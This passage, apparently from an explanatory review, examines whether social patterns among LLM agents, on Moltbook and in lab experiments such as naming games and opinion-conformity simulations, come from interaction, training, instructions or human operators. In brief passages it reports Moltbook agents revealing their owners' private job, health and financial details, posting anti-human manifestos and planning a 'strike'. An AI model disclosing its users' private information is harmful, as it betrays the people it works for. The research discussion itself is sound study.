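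The first vote gives one post two votes out of three. From then on, its expected share is two-thirds, and it finishes ahead of its rival three times out of four. If it also gets the second vote, it finishes ahead seven times out of eight. Once the two posts have a thousand votes between them, one more vote changes their shares by less than a tenth of a percentage point. The shares settle at a random value, and before the first vote every final split is equally likely. A late visitor would see a stable ranking and might reasonably, but wrongly, conclude that the leading post was better.

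In the urn, the losing post usually keeps a share of the votes, whereas in the naming game one name eliminates all the others. Inequality is more extreme when new posts or users keep joining and attention goes to those that already have it, a process network researchers call preferential attachment. This produces a power law, a distribution in which a few members have very large totals and most have very little.

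To support the engagement view, evidence must rule out the urn, which produces popular posts and ignored ones even though no trait makes a post more likely to succeed. As with the naming game, this can be tested by repetition. If attention selects for something, the same kind of post should keep succeeding, across separate runs or among many posts on one site.

### Larooij and Törnberg's simulated platform

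In *Can We Fix Social Media?*, Larooij and Törnberg (2025) built a small social network to find out how little a platform needs before the familiar problems of social media appear. It had 500 simulated users, whose personas came from the American National Election Studies, a large survey of US voters. GPT-4o-mini wrote their posts and made their decisions. At each of 10,000 steps, a randomly chosen user could comment on a news headline, repost something or follow someone. The user saw ten posts, five from accounts it followed and five popular ones from other accounts.

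Half of each feed on this platform favoured posts with many reposts, which is a simple engagement ranking and the first step of the loop described above. Larooij and Törnberg describe the platform as having no recommendation algorithm, which is true only in the sense that it had no complex or personalised one.

Three problems appeared in the five runs. The first was echo chambers, with about 92% of follower ties between members of the same party. The second was inequality, with the top 10% of users having 75–80% of followers and 10% of posts receiving 90% of reposts. The Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same amount and 1 when one member has everything, was 0.83 for followers and 0.94 for reposts. The third was that more partisan users received more attention, although the correlations were only 0.11 with followers and 0.09 with reposts.

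The third result is the closest to the selection term in the Price equation because it links a trait to success, but it is also by far the weakest. A correlation of 0.11 means that partisanship accounts for about 1% of the variation in follower numbers, and in one of the five runs the correlation was only 0.01. Attention on this platform was extremely concentrated, but not mainly on the most partisan users. This pattern looks much more like an urn process than selection for extreme content, and Larooij and Törnberg attribute the inequality to preferential attachment.

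They then tried six changes that other researchers had proposed as remedies, each in a more extreme form than a commercial site would accept.

| Change | Followers of the most-followed user | Main effects |
|---|---|---|
| None | 203 | – |
| Show posts from unfollowed accounts newest first | 56 | Much less inequality, but a stronger link between partisanship and attention |
| Favour posts with few reposts | 132 | Somewhat less inequality |
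| Favour posts from the other party | 188 | Little change |
| Favour posts that score high on empathy and reasoning | 168 | Weaker link between partisanship and attention, a few more ties across parties, slightly more inequality |
| Hide follower and repost counts | 190 | More following and reposting, but a similar network |
| Hide biographies | 192 | Little change |

Larooij and Törnberg conclude that the problems may lie in the basic structure of social media, where emotional reposting determines who becomes visible and therefore who gains followers. Their results support this more for some problems than for others. Replacing the popularity ranking with chronological order lowered the Gini coefficient from 0.83 to 0.51 for followers and from 0.94 to 0.73 for reposts, so the ranking caused much of the inequality. Hiding the counts did little, which suggests that popular posts gained mainly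 because more users saw them, and less because the counts impressed users.

The chronological feed left the echo chambers in place, so the popularity ranking was not their cause. It also strengthened the link between partisanship and attention. On the engagement view, that link should have weakened if the ranking was what favoured extreme users. Larooij and Törnberg suggest that extreme posts stand out more in a neutral feed. Another possibility is that a popularity ranking makes early luck matter so much that a post's content matters less.

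The simulation measured who gained followers and reposts. It did not measure whether users began to imitate the posts that did well, so it supports the claim that ranking concentrates attention, but not the further claim that this changes what a group produces.

### The objection that agents imitate descriptions of social media

Language models are trained on a great deal of text about social media, including research on echo chambers and influencers. Agents in a simulated network might therefore reproduce patterns from that text, and the result would look like an effect of the platform. Larooij and Törnberg (2025) raise this problem themselves, calling it data leakage, in their review of the field, *Validation is the central challenge for generative social simulation*.

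Models often seem able to identify the purpose of the experiment they are in. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2026) examines 576 social simulations from 350 papers. Its team gave the instructions from these studies to six leading models, which identified the purpose of the simulation in 65.2% of cases. About half of the prompts also contained constraints that determined the outcome in advance. The audit targets claims about human society, so it doesn't rule out using simulations to study groups of AI agents. If an agent seeks attention because it learned about influencers in training, the behaviour still occurs, but its cause is the training, and changing the feed might not help.

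More direct evidence comes from a later experiment on the same simulation framework. In *From Caricature to Collective Artifact*, Michailidis, Törnberg and Santos (2026) tested the effect of lines in the agents' personas about whom the user loves and hates, which party the user belongs to and how the user voted. With all these lines included, almost no ties formed between the parties. When the lines were removed, the share of ties that crossed parties rose towards the 21.5% that other researchers had found among US state legislators on Twitter, even though the agents still had an ideology and a list of political concerns. Removing the lines only from the public biographies, which other agents could see, had little effect.

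Michailidis and colleagues also questioned the agents before they interacted. With full personas, every agent described members of the opposing party as hypocritical, selfish and mean. In another test, they gave half of the agents the line "You love soccer" and the other half "You hate soccer". As the researchers removed the political lines, the network became more divided over soccer, though never as much as it had been over politics. The echo chambers therefore came largely from the personas. The link between partisanship and reposts also weakened without the political lines. The experiment did not measure inequality of attention.

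In an interview for Ouellette's *Study: Social media probably can't be fixed* (2025), Törnberg responds to doubts about realism by saying that such simulations describe a hypothetical world and are meant to find mechanisms that hold under many conditions. In support, he and Larooij found the same broad patterns with a Llama model and DeepSeek-R1. But these two language models learned from similar text, and other results vary more between models. When Sarangi and colleagues rebuilt another team's echo-chamber simulation, the correlation between neighbours' opinions was 0.41 when the agents ran on GPT-4o-mini and −0.11 when they ran on a small Qwen model.

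Models without any language answer the data leakage objection better, because their agents have no training data. In Törnberg's *Echo chambers can emerge without algorithmic personalization or a preference for homogeneity* (2026), 2,000 agents with fixed opinions belong to 20 communities. Each agent meets ten members of its community at a time and moves to a random new community if at most one of the ten agrees with it. The communities become almost completely uniform. Echo chambers can therefore form without data leakage, but here they form because agents leave, as in Schelling's model, and engagement plays no part. *Segregation Before Polarization* (Zhao, Sasahara and Chen, 2026) comes closer to the engagement view. Its agents are also numerical, but they repost messages near their own opinion, and this amplifies small differences that would otherwise have stayed unimportant.

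The objection is weakest against the inequality of attention. Larooij and Törnberg kept the model and personas the same and changed only the feed, and the inequality fell sharply. Training alone cannot explain that difference. Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, make a related argument about the naming game. A model may recognise the game, but its training doesn't determine which of several equivalent names a particular group will settle on, because that depends on the group's history. Similarly, a model may have learned that social networks have stars, but not which of 500 users will become one.

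This argument is weaker when applied to which kind of content spreads most, because different kinds of content are not equivalent options. Human writing contains plenty of evidence about which posts people share, so a model can learn from it that outrage and drama attract attention. If agents repost dramatic messages for that reason, selection is real and the covariance is positive, but the models already had this tendency before the site opened.

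## The view that the behaviour comes from training, instructions and human operators

Sceptics trace most of what groups of agents do to the people who run the agents, the instructions the agents follow, and the text the models were trained on. For example, if an agent reposts drama because its model learned from human writing that drama spreads, that preference came from training rather than from the group.

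Training, instructions and operators can each change while the others stay the same, so the sceptical case can be tested. Behaviour that operators drive should stop when they stop. Behaviour that comes from an instruction file should change when the file does. If it comes from training, it should persist through both changes and differ from one model to another. Moltbook's early outage tested the operators' influence, and its repeated changes to the instruction files tested the influence of instructions. The evidence on training comes mostly from laboratory experiments.

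### Human operators

An owner can shape an agent without writing any of its posts. *When Agents Talk* (2026), a study of manipulation and security risks on Moltbook, describes how owners use text files to set an agent's beliefs, tone, topics and posting rules, and likens the result to a "programmable persona". An owner can also dictate a post, and for a few days anyone could post as any agent because Moltbook had left its database unsecured. Li (2026) recounts this breach in *The Moltbook Illusion* and tries to work out which agents had a person behind them.

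Li's method relies on the site's original schedule, which had agents visit every four or more hours. An agent left alone should post at fairly even intervals, and a person who prompts it will make the intervals less even. Li measures unevenness with the coefficient of variation (CoV), which is the standard deviation of the gaps between posts divided by their average. Gaps that alternate between 3.5 and 4.5 hours have a CoV of 0.125, while gaps of 1, 1, 1 and 13 hours, which also average four hours, have a CoV of 1.3.

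Li collected 226,938 posts from the site's first fourteen days and classified the 9,838 authors who had posted at least five times. The other 82% of authors had posted too little to classify. Of the classified authors, 15.3% had a CoV below 0.5, which Li counts as autonomous, and 54.8% had a CoV above 1, which Li counts as human-influenced. The rest fell in between.

Timing alone doesn't justify these labels. The routine lets an agent decide at each visit whether to post. If it visits exactly on schedule and posts with probability *p* each time, the CoV of its gaps is √(1 − *p*), which is below 0.5 only when *p* is above 0.75. An agent that posts on half of its visits has a CoV of 0.71 and falls in the middle group even with no human involved. The change of schedule on 5 February causes a bigger error. An agent that followed the schedule exactly, leaving ten gaps of four hours and then forty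 gaps of half an hour, would have a CoV of 1.17, so Li's method would classify it as human-influenced.

Zerhoudi and colleagues examined the 100 busiest agents that were still active when data collection ended. All but one had irregular rhythms, yet their typical gaps were under four minutes and often under one, a pace only software could keep up. People may well have been running that software, but the rhythm does not show whether those people chose the words.

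Li's main evidence for the method comes from an outage. After the breach, Moltbook went offline and reset every agent's access token before reopening on 3 February. Li says the outage lasted 44 hours, but the paper's start and end times are 68 hours apart. Of the agents that posted in the first six hours after the restart, 87.7% had irregular rhythms, compared with 36.9% overall, and Li concludes that human-operated agents came back first.

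However, the reset meant that owners had to reconnect all agents, even independent ones. An early return is a sign of an attentive owner, who may or may not have written the posts. Li also reports that the share of active authors with regular rhythms rose from 9.2% just before the shutdown to 47.9% in the days after it. Li's explanation is that scheduled agents needed no manual reconfiguration and resumed before human operators did. This contradicts the paper's account of the first six hours.

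Li then found the first account to post each of six themes that had made Moltbook famous, and compared how common the themes were before and after the outage.

| Theme | Rhythm of first author | Decline after the outage | Li's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI consciousness | Irregular | 2.5-fold | Human |
| Crustafarianism, a lobster-themed religion | Irregular | 2.9-fold | Human |
| Cryptocurrency promotion | Irregular | 2.5-fold | Human |
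| Manifestos against humanity | In between | 7.2-fold | Human |
| Talk of "my human" | Unclassified | 3.9-fold | The site's instructions |
| Secret languages | Unclassified | 1.6-fold | Mixed |

Li stresses that no theme began with a clearly autonomous agent. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because Li could classify only four of the six authors who started themes. Only 15.3% of classifiable authors count as autonomous, so four picked at random would include no autonomous ones about 51% of the time.

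The declines aren't specific evidence of human influence either. Moltbook's skill.md suggested that agents post about something they had helped their human with, and talk of "my human" declined more than did three of the four themes that Li attributes to people. Interest in these topics may have faded. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Moltbook*, a second look at the site, the owner of the agent that founded Crustafarianism said that it happened "while I slept", but the author still suspects that people helped to keep the religion going.

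The evidence of human control is much stronger for spam. Four accounts, among them EnronEnjoyer and WinWard, wrote 131,399 of the 405,707 comments in Li's count (32.4%), nearly all on 5 February. When more than one of these accounts commented on the same post, the median gap between their comments was 12 seconds. Li infers that one person controlled all four, but their comments were more varied than ordinary ones, so a small team is also possible. In either case, somebody decided to flood the site, and about a third of the comments counted were not conversation among agents.

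Zerhoudi and colleagues write that Moltbook has no bot farms. They found 106,916 X accounts linked to agents, almost all of them to exactly one agent, and infer that each agent has its own human. But one person can open many X accounts, and Wiz counted an average of 88 agents per person. Of the linked X accounts, 98.8% had the default picture, and the median number of followers was zero, as would be expected if people had opened many of them only to register agents.

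### What agents pick up from their owners

Owners can also influence their agents without trying to. Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Transfer in AI Agents*, matched 10,659 agents with their owners' X accounts and compared their writing on 43 features, including topics, mood and sentence length. Agents tended to resemble their own owners on 37 of these features. For example, owners who wrote more about cryptocurrency tended to have agents that did too.

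The resemblance between agents and their owners is slight. The median rank correlation was 0.07 and the highest was 0.17, so an owner's rank accounts for at most about 3% of the variation in the agents' ranks. The true link may be somewhat stronger, because Luo and colleagues had at most ten tweets per owner. Most of the correlations held when they removed the agents whose timing suggested human control, which were up to a fifth of the total. More than a third of the agents also revealed personal information about their owners, such as jobs, health or finances, that did not appear in their public descriptions.

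Luo and colleagues think that agents absorb these traits through everyday work for their owners, partly because agents without a public description also resemble their owners. But the owner of such an agent may still have set these traits deliberately, by describing in a private SOUL.md how the agent should write.

Zerhoudi and colleagues come close to the opposite conclusion, that agents rarely inherit their owner's identity. They compared how owners and agents describe themselves and found a vocabulary overlap of only 1.9%. 62% of agents describe themselves as related to AI or technology and 18% as helpers or assistants, while owners favour words such as "founder" and "building". The two findings are compatible, since an agent can describe itself quite differently from its owner and still mention cryptocurrency slightly more than average because its owner does.

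### Instruction files

Moltbook's agents engage with each other less than people do on human social networks. In 1.3 million posts and 6.7 million comments from 40 days, Zerhoudi and colleagues found that only 3.3% of the links between agents ran both ways, compared with 22% on Twitter and 30–60% in other human communities. In 91.4% of threads with comments, the agent that wrote the post never returned, and in 85.6%, no comment received a reply.

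The routine in heartbeat.md explains much of the agents' behaviour. Until March, it prompted agents to comment and post but had no step for checking replies to their own posts. The advice to upvote good posts was in skill.md, a reference document, and not in the routine. This fits the fact that agents commented often and voted rarely.

Zerhoudi and colleagues treated the six changes to the files as natural experiments and, where they could, compared the week before each change with the week after.

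| Date | Change | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 31 January | Limit on comments | No visible effect |
| 5 February | Visits every 30 minutes | Posts with any comment fell from 90.1% to 32.0% |
| 8 February | Caps for new agents | Actions on an agent's first day fell from 32.9 to 4.0 |
| 14 February | Ban on cryptocurrency promotion in m/general | Daily cryptocurrency posts there fell from 24,055 to 4,167 |
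| 25 February | Maths puzzle and looser rules on following | Daily posts rose from 12,176 to 31,629, and the spam share from 8.3% to 15.6% |
| About 1 March | New routine | Daily posts fell from 33,868 to 17,616 |

They conclude that hard limits change behaviour immediately, while agents ignore soft advice until it becomes an explicit step. Activity shifted sharply after several of the changes, and after three of them it moved in roughly the intended direction. But every agent received each change at the same time, so there was no comparison group, and other events may have contributed.

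The caps on new agents are the best case for hard limits, since first-day activity fell by 88%. Almost all of the fall was in comments. First-day posts fell only from 3.78 to 3.57 per agent, still above the supposed maximum of three. The week before the caps included the record day for comments, with 2.2 million, so the starting figure may have been unusually high.

The ban on cryptocurrency promotion looks less effective given that posts on other subjects fell almost as much. Cryptocurrency's share of m/general fell only from 40.5% to 35.7%. Together with the daily counts, this implies that other posts fell by 79%, from about 35,300 a day to 7,500, while cryptocurrency posts fell by 83%. Most of the decline therefore had little to do with the subject of the ban. Posting was falling across the whole platform at the time.

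Some hard limits failed. The cap on comments had no visible effect, and spam nearly doubled after the maths puzzle was introduced, perhaps because looser rules on following took effect at the same time.

The new routine of early March is the best test of whether advice works once it becomes a step. It included instructions to reply first to activity on one's own posts, to upvote whatever one enjoyed, and not to post "just because it's been a while". Posting halved, although nothing enforced that last instruction. The other two instructions made little difference. The share of comments with an upvote rose from 4.4% to 4.8%, the share of posts with one fell slightly, and authors took part in 12.7% of their own threads, down from 13.1%. Zerhoudi and colleagues had only four days of data after the change, so these habits may have shifted later. So far, there is strong evidence that a written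 step changes how much agents post, but only weak evidence that it changes how they treat each other.

The files had less influence on what agents wrote about. Li found that only 2.46% of posts matched the topics that skill.md suggested, even though those posts received almost five times as many upvotes as the rest. Zerhoudi and colleagues attribute to the models whatever stayed the same through all six changes, including the agents' flattering tone and near-identical self-descriptions. They also attribute the absence of authors from their own threads to the models, although they had earlier blamed it on the missing step. Sorting causes by elimination is risky because a habit that survived six changes might not survive a seventh, and experiments can test the models' habits more directly.

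### Habits from training

Cultural attraction theory, which goes back to the anthropologist Dan Sperber, explains how shared habits of mind can shape a culture. People who retell a story rarely copy it exactly, and if most of them change it in the same direction, the versions become more alike. The form they approach is called an attractor. This process belongs to the transmission term of the Price equation.

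Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024), in *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, looked for attractors by having language models play the children's game in which players whisper a message along a line. A model received a human-written text, produced its own version and passed that to a fresh copy of itself, and so on for 50 steps. The experiment used six models, 20 starting texts and three instructions: to rephrase the text, to take inspiration from it, or to continue it. The researchers measured how toxic (rude or hostile), positive, difficult and long the text was at each step.

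They located the attractors by fitting a straight line, *y* = *I* + *sx*, where *x* is the value of a property in the first text and *y* is its value at the end of the chain. A text with the value *I*/(1 − *s*) would come out unchanged, so that is the attractor's position. Its strength is 1 − *s*. Suppose positivity runs from −1 to +1, with *I* = 0.4 and *s* = 0.2. The attractor is then at 0.5, with a strength of 0.8. A gloomy text starting at −0.6 ends at 0.28, and a cheerful one starting at 0.9 ends at 0.58. The chain has reduced the difference between them from 1.5 to 0.3.

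Every combination of model, instruction and property had an attractor by this definition. Toxicity had the strongest attractor, at a level close to zero, so rude texts soon became polite. The attractors were strongest when the model could continue the text freely and weakest when it had to rephrase it. This is relevant to Moltbook because the routine there lets the agent choose its subject, so the model's habits can shape much of what it writes.

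The results depended on the model, as the sceptics would expect. Texts became shorter with GPT-3.5 and longer with GPT-4o-mini. Fine-tuning, the extra training that turns a raw model into an assistant, moved the attractors for length and difficulty. With two Llama 3 models, the texts gathered around two levels of positivity, which the straight line misses because it can represent only one attractor.

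The experiment also shows a limit to the sceptical view. Mistral-7B's first version of a text was less toxic than Llama3-8B's, but after nine steps Llama3-8B's was much less toxic. Only the model and its instruction shaped these chains, yet a single answer wasn't enough to predict where they would end. Even if training fully explains a group's behaviour, a researcher can't always predict that behaviour by testing one member once.

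Unlike the models in these chains, the agents in Takata, Masumori and Ikegami's *Emergent Social Dynamics of LLM Agents in the El Farol Bar Problem* (2025) had no task. The title refers to a puzzle by the economist Brian Arthur about a bar in Santa Fe that is enjoyable unless more than about 60% of potential visitors come. Everyone has to decide whether to go without knowing what the others will do.

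Takata and colleagues placed 20 GPT-4o agents at random on a grid with a bar in the middle. The prompt told each agent its position and that it could move and send messages to nearby agents. Agents inside the bar also learned whether it was comfortable, and it became uncomfortable at 12 occupants. The prompt did not tell the agents to want to go in.

Most of them went anyway and invited others along the way. In ten runs, the number inside rose to the threshold and usually settled slightly above it. Agents inside chose to stay where they were 76.5% of the time when the bar was comfortable and 42.4% of the time when it was crowded, so they reacted to the crowding but not enough to end it.

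To find out where this behaviour came from, the team replaced the word "bar" with "library". In the bar version, agents gathered in groups before the bar filled up, and "together" was one of the most prominent words in their messages. In the library version, they mostly went in separately, and the word largely disappeared. Nothing else about the simulation had changed, so GPT-4o must have learned this difference from human writing.

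The same comparison weakens the main result, because agents also went to the library. They may have been heading for the only named place on the grid rather than acting on a learned preference for bars. Training seems to have had more influence on how they went than on whether they went.

### Agents with nothing at stake

Downes, Milletich and Hirst (2026), in *Same Method, Different Task*, argue more broadly from how language models learn. A model learns to predict text about other people's lives, and it neither gains nor loses when those people cooperate or cheat. Downes and colleagues therefore call agents built on such models "predictors, not parties". They accept that groups of these agents produce emergent patterns, as the Game of Life does with no model at all. But they argue that cooperation, bargaining and the punishment of cheats exist only where somebody could do better by acting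 against the group, so an agent without interests can imitate these behaviours but cannot take part in them.

Their pilot experiment involved 540 agents from three model families: Claude, Llama and Amazon's Nova. Groups of four drew materials from a shared stock over eight rounds, and each agent could take up to 36 units a round. There were three versions:

- The prompt described the payoffs, but they had no consequences.
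- Each agent had a reserve of 50 units, paid 20 units a round in costs, and left the game for good if its reserve ran out.
- The prompt told the same story without saying what happened to the materials.

An agent with a reserve needed to take an average of (8 × 20 − 50)/8 = 13.75 units a round to last the game. After the final round, the remaining agents stated how much they would take at each of ten levels of withdrawal by the others.

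The main hypothesis was that agents with a reserve would base their answers on their own costs when others took little. This held for Llama and Nova, whose agents asked for 12.1 and 8.8 units less than when the payoffs had no consequences, but Claude's answers did not change. A second hypothesis, that real consequences would make the mix of strategies more like that of humans, held only for Nova, and only marginally.

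None of the agents was a free rider, meaning one that takes the maximum whatever the others do. In a well-known experiment with people that used a different game, about 30% of the participants were free riders. Between 22% and 32% of the agents with a reserve went bankrupt, depending on the model. Claude's agents took 13.4 units a round on average, just short of what they needed.

Downes and colleagues disclose a serious flaw in this design. The program granted every request in full, even when the stock could not cover it, and always refilled an empty stock to 30 units. No agent's choice could affect another, so the game contained no dilemma and free riders had nothing to exploit. They acknowledge that this flaw alone could explain the absence of free riders.

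They still find it suggestive that agents held back when taking more would have saved them and harmed nobody, as if the agents were following the story in the prompt and not the actual rules. But the agents had to rely on the story, and a person who believed it might have held back too. Every agent in a version also received the same prompt, so the lack of variety may only reflect a lack of different personas. The pilot shows that two of the three models respond to a running balance that can eliminate them from the game. Whether models lack interests of their own remains untested.

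Even if the argument is correct, it does little to weaken the interaction view. Downes and colleagues list conventions, the spread of ideas and shifts of opinion among what predictors can reproduce, because these need only transmission and local rules. The argument is a bigger problem for the stronger version of the engagement view, in which agents write to win votes. An agent loses nothing when its post fails, so if it does seek votes, it may be imitating people who care about them.

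### Imitation with real effects

Defenders of research on Moltbook reply that imitated behaviour can matter as much as the real thing. Astral Codex Ten asks whether agents' posts have real causes and effects, leaving aside whether the agents mean what they write. For example, it asks whether an agent that complains about a cryptocurrency project is actually working on one and would avoid the next if it had the choice, and whether followers of a religion that forbids using software tools on the Sabbath stop using them at work. The post compares this to a man at a Renaissance fair who plays a barbarian warlord so faithfully that he raises a horde, robs the bank and overthrows the mayor, by which point it makes little difference whether he is acting.

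Much of Moltbook did poorly on this test in its first days. One agent thanked another for a better way of working and said it had spent weeks debating software designs, although no agent at the time could work on a problem for weeks. Three agents planned a strike for 1 March, but their demands were too vague for anyone to meet. Other behaviour passes easily. An agent that posts its owner's medical or financial details does the owner the same harm whether it is confiding in friends or imitating someone who does.

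The reply is that the behaviour can be important even if it comes from training or from people. But its origin still matters to anyone who wants to change it. Someone who rewrites an instruction file will still have to deal with spammers separately, and banning them will not alter what a model learned about bars.

### Patterns that the sceptical view does not explain

Finding the first person to post about a theme does not explain why the theme spread. Li counted 14,783 posts and comments about consciousness after the first one, while thousands of other posts from the same days, many by equally determined owners, led to nothing. Chatbots' readiness to discuss consciousness may explain some of the difference, but it cannot explain why one of two similar posts spread and the other did not.

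The distribution of attention is also hard to trace to any owner or file. De Marzo and colleagues found that popularity on Moltbook follows power laws and that interest in a post fades over time, much as on human sites. Nobody wrote an instruction about how to spread votes over four million posts, but cumulative advantage produces such inequality without one. They also found that, unlike on human sites, upvotes grow less than proportionally as discussions grow. The sceptics have a good explanation for this difference, which is that the routine included commenting but not voting.

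Other evidence suggests that agents respond to each other in ways that their set-up does not specify. *MoltNet* (2026), a study of 148,000 Moltbook agents, reports that they post more after a popular post and drift from the personas in their profiles. In the bar experiment, all 20 agents ran on the same model with the same basic prompt and differed only in their positions, memories and conversations, yet some waited outside until the end while others went in.

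Astral Codex Ten describes one agent influencing another. AI-Noon, an agent that reminds its owner of Islamic prayer times, wrote about *ikhlas*, or sincerity. Another agent, Eudaemon_0, adopted the idea and began to bring it up everywhere. Nothing suggests that Eudaemon_0's owner asked for this, although a messaging app the owner built may have kept AI-Noon's words in the agent's prompt. Training made both agents able to discuss sincerity, but Eudaemon_0 got this version of the idea from AI-Noon.

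One such case proves little, and an unseen instruction is always possible on a site as disorderly as Moltbook. The sceptical view is harder to defend for laboratory groups that settle on an option their members do not prefer when asked one at a time.

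## Whether interaction changes what agents would do alone

The view that interaction explains a group's behaviour fails if each agent only does what it would have done alone. To test this, a researcher needs to know what one agent does by itself, what a group of the same agents does, and whether repeated runs end the same way. Two laboratory studies come closest to providing all of this. In one, agents earn points for choosing the same name as each other, and in the other they state opinions for no reward.

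### The naming game with language models

In the main experiment by Ashery and colleagues, 24 agents share a pool of ten letters. At each step, two randomly paired agents each pick a letter without seeing the other's choice. Each gains 100 points if the letters match and loses 50 if they differ. The prompt shows an agent both players' letters and the points from its last five rounds, and instructs it to maximise its own total. It describes a two-player game and never mentions a group, so agents have no reason to seek agreement beyond matching their current partner.

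Groups of all four models agreed on a letter anyway. Llama 3, Llama 3.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so by about population round 15, and Llama 2 took longer. Population rounds measure time in a way that adjusts for group size. Groups of 200 agents also agreed, as did groups that chose from the whole alphabet. Several letters were usually about equally popular at first, and then one quickly displaced the rest.

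In the mathematical naming game, every name has the same chance of winning, but in the agent groups some letters won much more often than others, and the favourites differed between models. Individual preferences explain part of this. When the pool was the whole alphabet, Llama 3 agents overwhelmingly picked A before they had any memory, and their groups settled on A. When the pool was ten letters that didn't include A, Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 agents still had first-choice preferences. Llama 2 and Claude agents had no detectable preferences among those ten letters, but their groups still favoured some of them.

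The comparison is clearest with only two letters, Q and M.

| Model | First choices of M, with an empty memory | Groups that settled on M |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 48.7% | 40 of 40 |
| Llama 3.1 | 50.8% | 40 of 40 |
| Llama 2 | 50.1% | 36 of 40 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 50.2% | 26 of 40 |

None of the first-choice figures differs significantly from 50%, so the groups show collective bias, meaning that they settle on one option more often than their members' individual preferences would predict. The Llama results are strong evidence of this. Claude's are weaker, because 40 tosses of a fair coin would give a split of 26 to 14 or wider about 8% of the time. The size of the bias also varies with the pair of names. Llama 3 groups chose X over Y, and Alice over Bob, in all 40 runs, but F over J in only 24.

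### How the bias arises

Ashery and colleagues traced the bias in Llama 3.1 by looking at an agent's first three choices. The first choice is split almost evenly between the two letters. On the second, an agent that matched its partner in the first round repeats its letter 99.4% of the time, and one that failed to match switches 97.3% of the time. These reactions nearly cancel out, and the letter M's share of second choices is 48.7%. Its share rises to 56.3% by the third choice.

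Most of the difference comes from agents with mixed experience. An agent that played M and met Q, then played Q and met M, chooses M next 84.8% of the time. An agent that played Q first and M second, with the letters reversed throughout, chooses Q next only 45.1% of the time. These two figures would be equal if the model treated the letters as interchangeable. Once M has a small lead, agents meet it more often in successful rounds, which increases the lead.

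This result partly supports the sceptics. Llama 3.1 had these reactions before any group formed, and the group only supplied the histories that triggered them. Fine-tuning doesn't seem to be responsible, because the base model, choosing between two random strings, picked one of them 50.6% of the time on the first choice and 63.0% on the second. Pretraining is therefore a likely source.

A simple test of one agent would have given the wrong forecast. With an empty memory, Llama 3.1 has no significant preference, and after one round it leans very slightly towards Q, yet every group settled on M. To predict this, a researcher would need to know how the agent reacts to each possible history and how often each history occurs in a group. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2025) extends the experiment to more pairs of words and finds that interaction can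 strengthen an individual preference, create one where there was none, or reverse it. The reversals are the clearest evidence that a group may not do what its members would do alone.

The sociologists Christopher Barrie and Petter Törnberg objected that the agreement was trivial, since agents that repeat whatever worked last will converge. Flint Ashery and colleagues replied that repeating what worked helps a pair but can keep a group divided, because different pairs first succeed with different letters. They also asked several models whether the prompt described a game against one player or a whole population, and every answer was one player. This makes it unlikely that the agents were acting out a remembered account of how populations reach agreement.

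### Committed minorities

Ashery and colleagues tested how hard it is to change a group's established convention. They started groups in which every agent remembered only successful rounds with the same letter. They then added agents that always played the other letter, and looked for the smallest number that made the whole group switch.

| Model | Group size | Needed to overturn Q | Needed to overturn M |
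|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 48 | 1 (2%) | 6 (13%) |
| Llama 3.1 | 24 | 0 | 10 (42%) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24 | 5 (21%) | 5 (21%) |
| Llama 2 | 24 | 11 (46%) | 16 (67%) |

A similar experiment with people put the tipping point at about 25%, and the Claude result is the closest to that figure. The Claude result is also good evidence for the interaction view, because five committed agents were enough to make the others give up a letter that had worked in every round they could remember, whichever of the two letters it was.

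The Llama 3.1 results support the opposite view. Its groups abandoned Q without any committed agents, so the model's own tendencies overrode a unanimous convention. The exact thresholds are also less certain than they appear in the table. Llama 3 had only three runs per condition and a shorter memory than the other models. For the others, a switch counted only if it happened within 30 population rounds, so a smaller minority might have succeeded with more time.

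### Opinions without a reward

*In Search of Machine Normativity* (2026) points out that the game rewards agents for matching, and that such rewards are known to produce conventions. According to this criticism, the experiment shows that language models can sustain a norm when they have an incentive to, but not what they would do without one.

The conformity study by De Marzo and colleagues has no payoffs. Each of 50 agents supports one of two opinions. At each step, the program picks an agent at random, shows it the current opinions of the other 49, and asks which opinion it wants to support. If the options are coffee and tea, the agent reads 49 lines stating that pZk supports coffee, j3f supports tea and so on. The names and the order of the lines are random. The agent has no memory of earlier steps, and the prompt doesn't tell it which opinion it held before.

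The study covered nine models and 100 pairs of opinions, most of them political but six harmless, such as cats versus dogs. For nearly every model and pair, the probability of choosing the first option followed the tanh curve of the mean-field model. Two parameters therefore describe each combination, a majority force β and a built-in preference *h*. The mean-field model predicts a metastable state on the disfavoured side wherever *h* is below the limit *h*c.

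More than 60% of the opinion pairs were below the limit for Gemma 3 27B, compared with about 60% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and about 30% for OpenAI's GPT-5 mini. Smaller models such as Llama 3.1 8B followed the majority less closely and had fewer pairs below the limit. To check the prediction, the team took 20 random pairs for each model and ran each pair ten times, starting with 95% of the group on the disfavoured side. The limit separated the pairs for which the group stayed on that side from those for which it returned to the favoured side.

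Two of Gemma's pairs show the difference. One was about whether self-identification or biological sex should determine gender classification. Every group that started evenly split moved to self-identification. When 30% of the agents started with self-identification, some groups ended on each side, and when 10% did, nearly all ended on biological sex. The model and the prompt were the same each time, so the differences between these results came from the starting split.

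On the other pair, renewable energy and fossil fuels, every group ended on renewable energy, even when nearly all of its agents started on fossil fuels. Gemma's preference was strong enough to rule out a metastable state, and interaction could not override it. Llama 3.1 8B had no metastable state on the gender pair, so the result depends on the model as well as the question.

### Unyielding agents that leave again

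De Marzo and colleagues also tested whether a temporary push can have a lasting effect. They added 35 unyielding agents to a group of 50 Gemma agents that had settled on self-identification. The group switched to the other option and stayed there after the unyielding agents left. On the energy pair, they added 225 unyielding agents, four and a half times the number of ordinary ones, but the group went back to renewable energy once the unyielding agents were gone.

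These agents have no memory. The first group stays with the new option because each agent, on its turn, reads a list in which nearly every agent supports that option.

The mean-field model also predicts how many unyielding agents it takes. Let *z* be the number of unyielding agents divided by the number of ordinary ones. If the unyielding agents all support B, an ordinary agent sees a lead for A of

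*M* = (*m* − *z*)/(1 + *z*)

where *m* is the lead among the ordinary agents. The steady states are now the solutions of *m* = tanh[β(*M* + *h*)]. As *z* grows, the stable state on A's side eventually vanishes, just as one does when *h* reaches *h*c. The value of *z* at which this happens is the tipping point.

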